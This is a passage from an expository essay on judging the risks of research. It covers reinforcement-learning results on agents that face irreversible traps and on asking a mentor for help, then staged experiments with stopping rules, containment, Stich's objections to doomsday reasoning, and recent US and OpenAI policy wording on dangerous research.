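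Someone who believes that only doing the research reveals its dangers could point out that it took the Castle Bravo explosion to expose the neglected lithium reaction. A small laboratory measurement would have been enough to find it, but the designers had to know that this measurement, among all the possible ones, was worth making. This objection is strong against any forecast that depends on a complete list of processes. It is weaker against bounding arguments with wide margins, which can hold even if some processes are left out, and it does not count against the claim that the reaction could have been found more safely.

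We can't estimate from these cases how often assessments fail, because people remember the cases for being dramatic. If 10 of 1,000 assessments were wrong, and a wrong one were 100 times as likely to become famous as a right one, about half of the famous ones would be wrong, although the true rate was 1%. The cases can also make failures look too rare, because hazards that nobody thought to assess, such as the burns from early X-ray tubes, don't appear among the assessments.

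The record is even less informative about dangers that would kill everyone, because anyone able to look back will find no such disaster, whether the scientists were careful or lucky. The Earth's survival of cosmic rays has the same limitation as evidence.

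## Exploring when some mistakes cannot be undone

The checker in the proofs about programs has a complete text to read, but researchers are more like someone who learns how an unfamiliar machine works by pressing its buttons. Computer scientists call this reinforcement learning. An agent (a person, a robot or a whole research community) repeatedly chooses an action, sees what happens and receives a reward. Some environments contain traps, states from which the agent cannot recover.

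*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two possible actions, one bringing high reward forever and the other low reward forever, and it cannot tell beforehand which is which. If it takes the first action with probability p, its chance of permanent low reward is p if the first action is the bad one and 1 − p if the second is. At least one of these chances is 50% or more, so no way of choosing is safe in both cases.

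Most theoretical work on learning avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, for example because someone regularly resets it to its starting state.

### Why a thorough explorer meets the traps

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that without this assumption a very thorough agent is doomed. Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The value of its situation is the average reward it can expect from then on, with distant rewards counting for less. Let h be everything the agent has done and seen so far, V(h) the value it achieves and V*(h) the best value still achievable. The agent is asymptotically optimal if

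V*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1

in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This is a very broad class, but the standard is also lenient. It compares the agent only with what is still possible from its present position, so an agent in a trap where every action pays nothing counts as optimal.

The theorem's one assumption about the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", is that nothing the agent can do brings its value ever closer to 1, the maximum. The main step of the proof is to show that an agent in such an environment must try everything again and again.

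1. Suppose the agent opens a certain door n times and then never again, although it keeps passing the door.
2. Imagine a second environment that is the same except that opening the door once more brings the maximum reward forever. A computer could calculate this environment's probabilities too, so the guarantee covers it.
3. The two environments differ only after an attempt that the agent never makes. Its experience is therefore the same in both, and it leaves the door shut in both.
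4. In the second environment, the agent could get a value of 1 every time it passes the door, but the value it achieves stays below 1. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.

The same reasoning applies to any plan a computer could carry out in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If such a plan has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. With ε at 1 in 1,000, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

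The agent can escape destruction only if the opportunities for it stop recurring, in which case Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. This would not handicap a chess program, but a person with no way of coming to harm could do very little, since even climbing a ladder carries the risk of falling. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated. They prove nearly the same result for agents that meet a weaker standard, in which only the average gap has to shrink to zero.

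### How fast the risk adds up

The theorem is about an infinite future and gives no estimate of how soon the agent will be destroyed. This depends on how the risk changes from step to step. If each of 100 independent steps has a 1% chance of leading into a trap, the chance of avoiding them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses the same kind of product to measure an agent's safety. Each factor is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step given that none has happened yet, so the product is correct even if the steps are not independent.

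The distinction matters when the risk comes from a single unknown fact. Suppose researchers think there is a 1% chance that every experiment in a series of 100 is deadly, and that otherwise all are harmless. The chance of avoiding disaster is then 99%, because surviving the first experiment shows that the others are safe.

The risk can also fall as the agent learns.

| Risk of a trap at step t | Chance of surviving 100 steps | A million steps | Forever |
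|---|---|---|---|
| 1% at every step | 37% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 1% divided by t | 95% | 87% | 0 |
| 1% at first, then halving each time | 98% | 98% | 98% |

An agent has some chance of surviving forever only if its risks, added over all future steps, come to a finite total, as in the last row, where they add up to 2%. The theorem rules out that row for an asymptotically optimal agent that keeps having opportunities to destroy itself, because such an agent must keep taking them. The theorem alone doesn't rule out the middle row, where the agent spaces out its dangerous experiments more and more. That agent is certain to be destroyed eventually but would probably survive a million steps.

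### Giving up the guarantee or asking for help

The simplest escape is to give up the guarantee of doing well in every environment. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between two actions according to its own odds. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 after that, and the agent thinks it 25% likely that the date has already come and 50% likely that it never will. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Trying the second action once at the start, and returning to the first if it fails, is worth

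0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59,

which beats the 0.5 from playing safe. But if the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the chance that the date will ever come at only 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 1/103 + 102/103 × 0.45, or about 0.46, so the agent never tries again. In some worlds it thereby misses a fortune, but if the second action could also be a trap, it would have even more reason to stop.

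People make the same choice. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

An agent can also avoid the problem if it knows in advance which actions are disastrous, or knows one way of behaving that is certainly safe. It then no longer has to allow for every conceivable environment, so the argument about the door fails.

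The remaining option is to explore under a mentor's guidance. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it hands over control falls to zero. The mentor can perform far below the best possible level but must not cause the disaster everyone wants to prevent. A mentor may also avoid some very dangerous actions just because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without recognising the danger.

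How often must such an agent ask? Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that in general it must ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. It can ask more and more rarely if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn from examples, and if what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Let x be the present situation and x′ one in which the agent has seen the mentor act. The second condition is that copying the mentor's action from x′ lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe in x by at most

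L × (distance between x and x′)

for some fixed number L. If L is 0.05 and the distance is 0.1, copying adds at most half a percentage point of risk.

In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments with infinitely many states and no return to the start. The agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor tends to zero, but possibly very slowly. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on the shortfall after T steps shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Shrinking it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps when n is 1, and 10²² times as many when n is 10. An agent may do better than this bound, but the bound has little practical value when n is large.

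Research groups have guides too, such as supervisors, records of earlier projects, and natural events like the cosmic-ray collisions used in the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. A guide is useful only if it covers something close to the new case. In a field with no similar precedent, a cautious agent would ask at every step for help that no guide could give.

The theorem is most relevant to the view that society should do as much research as possible because nobody can tell what will pay off. Taken literally, this means trying everything, and in a world where ways to destroy it keep turning up, trying everything ends up destroying it. But actual funders choose among projects, and no funder promises to find the best outcome in every conceivable world, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary research leads to catastrophe.

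### Small steps and stopping rules

A group that cannot predict where a line of research will lead can still pursue it in stages. After each small step, it measures the result and uses a stopping rule fixed beforehand to decide whether to continue.

Suppose a chemist wants to make larger batches of a substance whose production gives off heat. The mixture must stay below 80 degrees. Her last batch reached 50 degrees, her thermometer can be wrong by 2 degrees, and she knows that each extra 100 grams raises the peak by at most 4 degrees. She can therefore add up to

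(80 − 50 − 2) / 4 = 7

lots of 100 grams, then measure again and repeat the calculation. She doesn't need to predict the exact temperature, but she does need the limit of 4 degrees. It resembles the number L above, because it lets her apply what she has learned to similar cases. If large batches behave differently, as large haystacks do, one more step may be too many.

Staging works badly when the danger has a threshold. If each infected person infects R others on average and R is below 1, an outbreak will die out after an average of 1/(1 − R) cases for each initial one. That is 5 cases when R is 0.8, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At 1 or above there is no such limit. A rule based on the size of past outbreaks would therefore give a late warning. A rule based on R would be better, but nobody can safely measure R among people for a virus made in a laboratory.

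A stopping rule also has to cover the whole series. A group that accepts any single step with a 1% risk may take 100 of them, for a combined risk of about 63%, which it would have refused at the start. If it is willing to accept about 5% in total, it must stop after five steps, since 1 − 0.99⁵ is about 4.9%. Setting the rule beforehand matters because researchers who choose the limit after seeing results can easily find a reason for one more step, especially if money or careers depend on it.

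### What containment can limit

In the 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some people feared that an altered bacterium would cause an epidemic. Stich (1978), in *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, pointed out that for this to happen, an experiment would have to produce a harmful bacterium, and the bacterium would have to escape, survive in nature and compete with wild microbes. Scientists could measure the chances of escape and survival fairly directly. If these were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, for example, the chance of an epidemic would be at most 1 in 100,000, however uncertain the other two steps were.

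This argument puts an upper bound on the risk, and containment lowers that bound by making escape less likely. But Stich multiplies the probabilities as if the events were independent, and they may not be. A strain that resists disinfectant, for example, is more likely both to escape and to survive outside. The second probability should therefore be the chance that a strain survives once it has escaped, which may be much higher than 1 in 100. The bound also covers only one experiment. Ten thousand experiments with a risk of 1 in 100,000 each have a combined risk of about 10%.

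Containment does much less to reduce knowledge hazard, because the measurement that triggers the stopping rule may itself be the dangerous discovery. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who threw away their virus stocks after a surprising and possibly hazardous result. This removes the risk that the stocks will leak, but the researchers still remember what they did.

Stopping can also draw attention to the result. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public argument over whether to release information spreads it and shows bad actors which approaches experts consider dangerous. They report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme. If a group publishes every stage of its work and then stops publishing, outsiders can guess that the next stage worked.

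To limit knowledge hazard, the group has to stop before the measurement that would reveal the dangerous fact. Lewis and colleagues compare a harmful project to a puzzle in which the piece that is hardest to find is the most hazardous to reveal. A stopping rule could allow work on the pieces that are easy to find and require a review before anyone looks for the hard one. The reviewers would need to know roughly where the hard piece lies, but not what it looks like. With staged pursuit, the group makes several shorter forecasts instead of one long one.

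### Stopping whenever catastrophe is possible

A simpler policy is to stop whenever nobody can rule out a catastrophe. Stich calls the reasoning behind it the "doomsday scenario" argument. According to this argument, no one can guarantee that a recombinant DNA experiment will not produce a bacterium that wipes out humanity, and such a disaster would be so bad that no benefit could justify even a tiny chance of it. Stich quotes a union spokesman who thought people should treat even the smallest possibility of disaster as a certainty.

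A better argument for this policy than treating possibilities as certainties is that extinction is irreversible, while people can resume a project they stopped by mistake. The possible loss may also be so large that even a tiny probability of it matters. Nobody can reliably show that a new kind of experiment is safe enough, partly because the argument for its safety could itself be wrong.

Stich objects that the policy would forbid almost all scientific research and much of ordinary life. There is a small but nonzero probability that the next compound a chemist makes will be a carcinogen far worse than plutonium, or that a pollination experiment will produce a weed that ruins the world's harvests.

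He also argues that the policy contradicts itself, because stopping research has a non-zero chance of leading to catastrophe too. If the climate changed quickly, people might need to alter crops to prevent a famine, and a ban on recombinant DNA research could leave them without the knowledge to do it. He compares the doomsday argument to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of hell is too much to risk. An equally small chance of a jealous rival god who punishes Christians would support the opposite conclusion.

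Opponents of the July 2026 US policy make a similar point. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than accept the risk of prohibiting the research.

Both of Stich's objections work against a rule that depends on possibility alone. They don't show that the two risks are equal, and sometimes waiting is clearly the smaller one. Suppose a year's delay means losing 1 unit, and an experiment has a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 units, an expected loss of 10. Waiting is worthwhile if people would learn enough during the year to reduce that expected loss by more than a tenth.

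Stich takes a milder rule more seriously. It forbids an activity unless people know "with considerable assurance" that disaster is very unlikely. Ordinary chemistry can pass this test, but not one that requires absolute certainty. Stich objects that the rule ignores benefits. Rules that merely give harm more weight than benefits have a different problem, because they need a baseline for what counts as harm. If research normally goes ahead, a ban harms the patients the research would have cured, but if it normally doesn't, allowing it harms the people it will make ill.

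He rejects any attempt to prevent knowledge hazard by restricting the research most likely to produce it, because the history of science is too unpredictable. Biologists found the crucial tool for joining DNA while studying restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA, in a field others considered unexciting. He thinks governments would have to restrict all of molecular biology to prevent such discoveries.

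The example shows that restrictions on obviously dangerous work will miss some dangerous knowledge, though not necessarily all of it. A project designed to defeat a vaccine is more likely to reveal how to do so than a study of bacterial enzymes is. Stich would rather prevent misuse than discovery, and he thinks it is unwarranted pessimism to fear that people will always do whatever technology allows. His preference is reasonable when a method needs a government's resources, but less so when thousands of small groups could use it and any one of them could cause a disaster.

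### How institutions word the test

For a time, the US test was whether a result was "reasonably anticipated". The U.S. Government's 2024 policy used these words for proposals that might involve making or using pathogens with greater pandemic potential. According to the University of Georgia's *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential*, the policy took effect on 6 May 2025, and one category combined the test with a list of more than 80 agents and toxins.

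The U.S. Government replaced that policy on 20 July 2026, moving from lists of agents to a broader judgement of whether work has a "substantial risk" of one of the seven dangerous outcomes. The relevant consequences now explicitly include information hazards. Independent reviewers may check a random sample of up to 25% of the projects that scientists have declared outside the definition.

The policy takes time to put into effect. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, announced on 28 July in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that it was working to implement the policy. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance on oversight, and institutions had 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to set up review committees. Until the agencies' guidance and reviews are in place, an earlier order suspends federal funding even for work that only might have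 a dangerous outcome. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in a summary of 17 November that stopping everyone in the United States from doing such work would need further legislation.

OpenAI has used wording that requires less evidence of danger. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached a critical level of capability, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classed the model as critical for cybersecurity, and two days later it began a limited release. OpenAI therefore responded to the doubt by tightening controls rather than stopping permanently.

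The three wordings can lead to different decisions about the same project. Neither US policy sets a percentage for its test, so the table gives only a plausible reading, with "cannot rule out" taken literally.

| Chance of the dangerous outcome | "Reasonably anticipated" | "Substantial risk" | "Cannot rule out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Met | Met | Met |
| 10% | Doubtful | Probably met | Met |
| One in a million | Not met | Not met | Met |
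| Nobody can estimate it | Unclear | Unclear | Met |

The US tests are hardest to apply to the last row, because both require a forecast. If experts have no basis for one, the decision depends on whether the reviewer needs evidence of danger to refuse the project or evidence of safety to approve it.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a training run for the most capable AI models could continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated purpose. Like the programmers who must supply a proof with their code, the developer would have to make the case, and an unanswered question would count against continuing. If the case had to rule out every possible catastrophe, Stich's first objection would apply and no run could continue. If it had to show only that the risk was below some limit, someone would have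 to choose the limit and check the argument, preferably someone who would not profit from the run.
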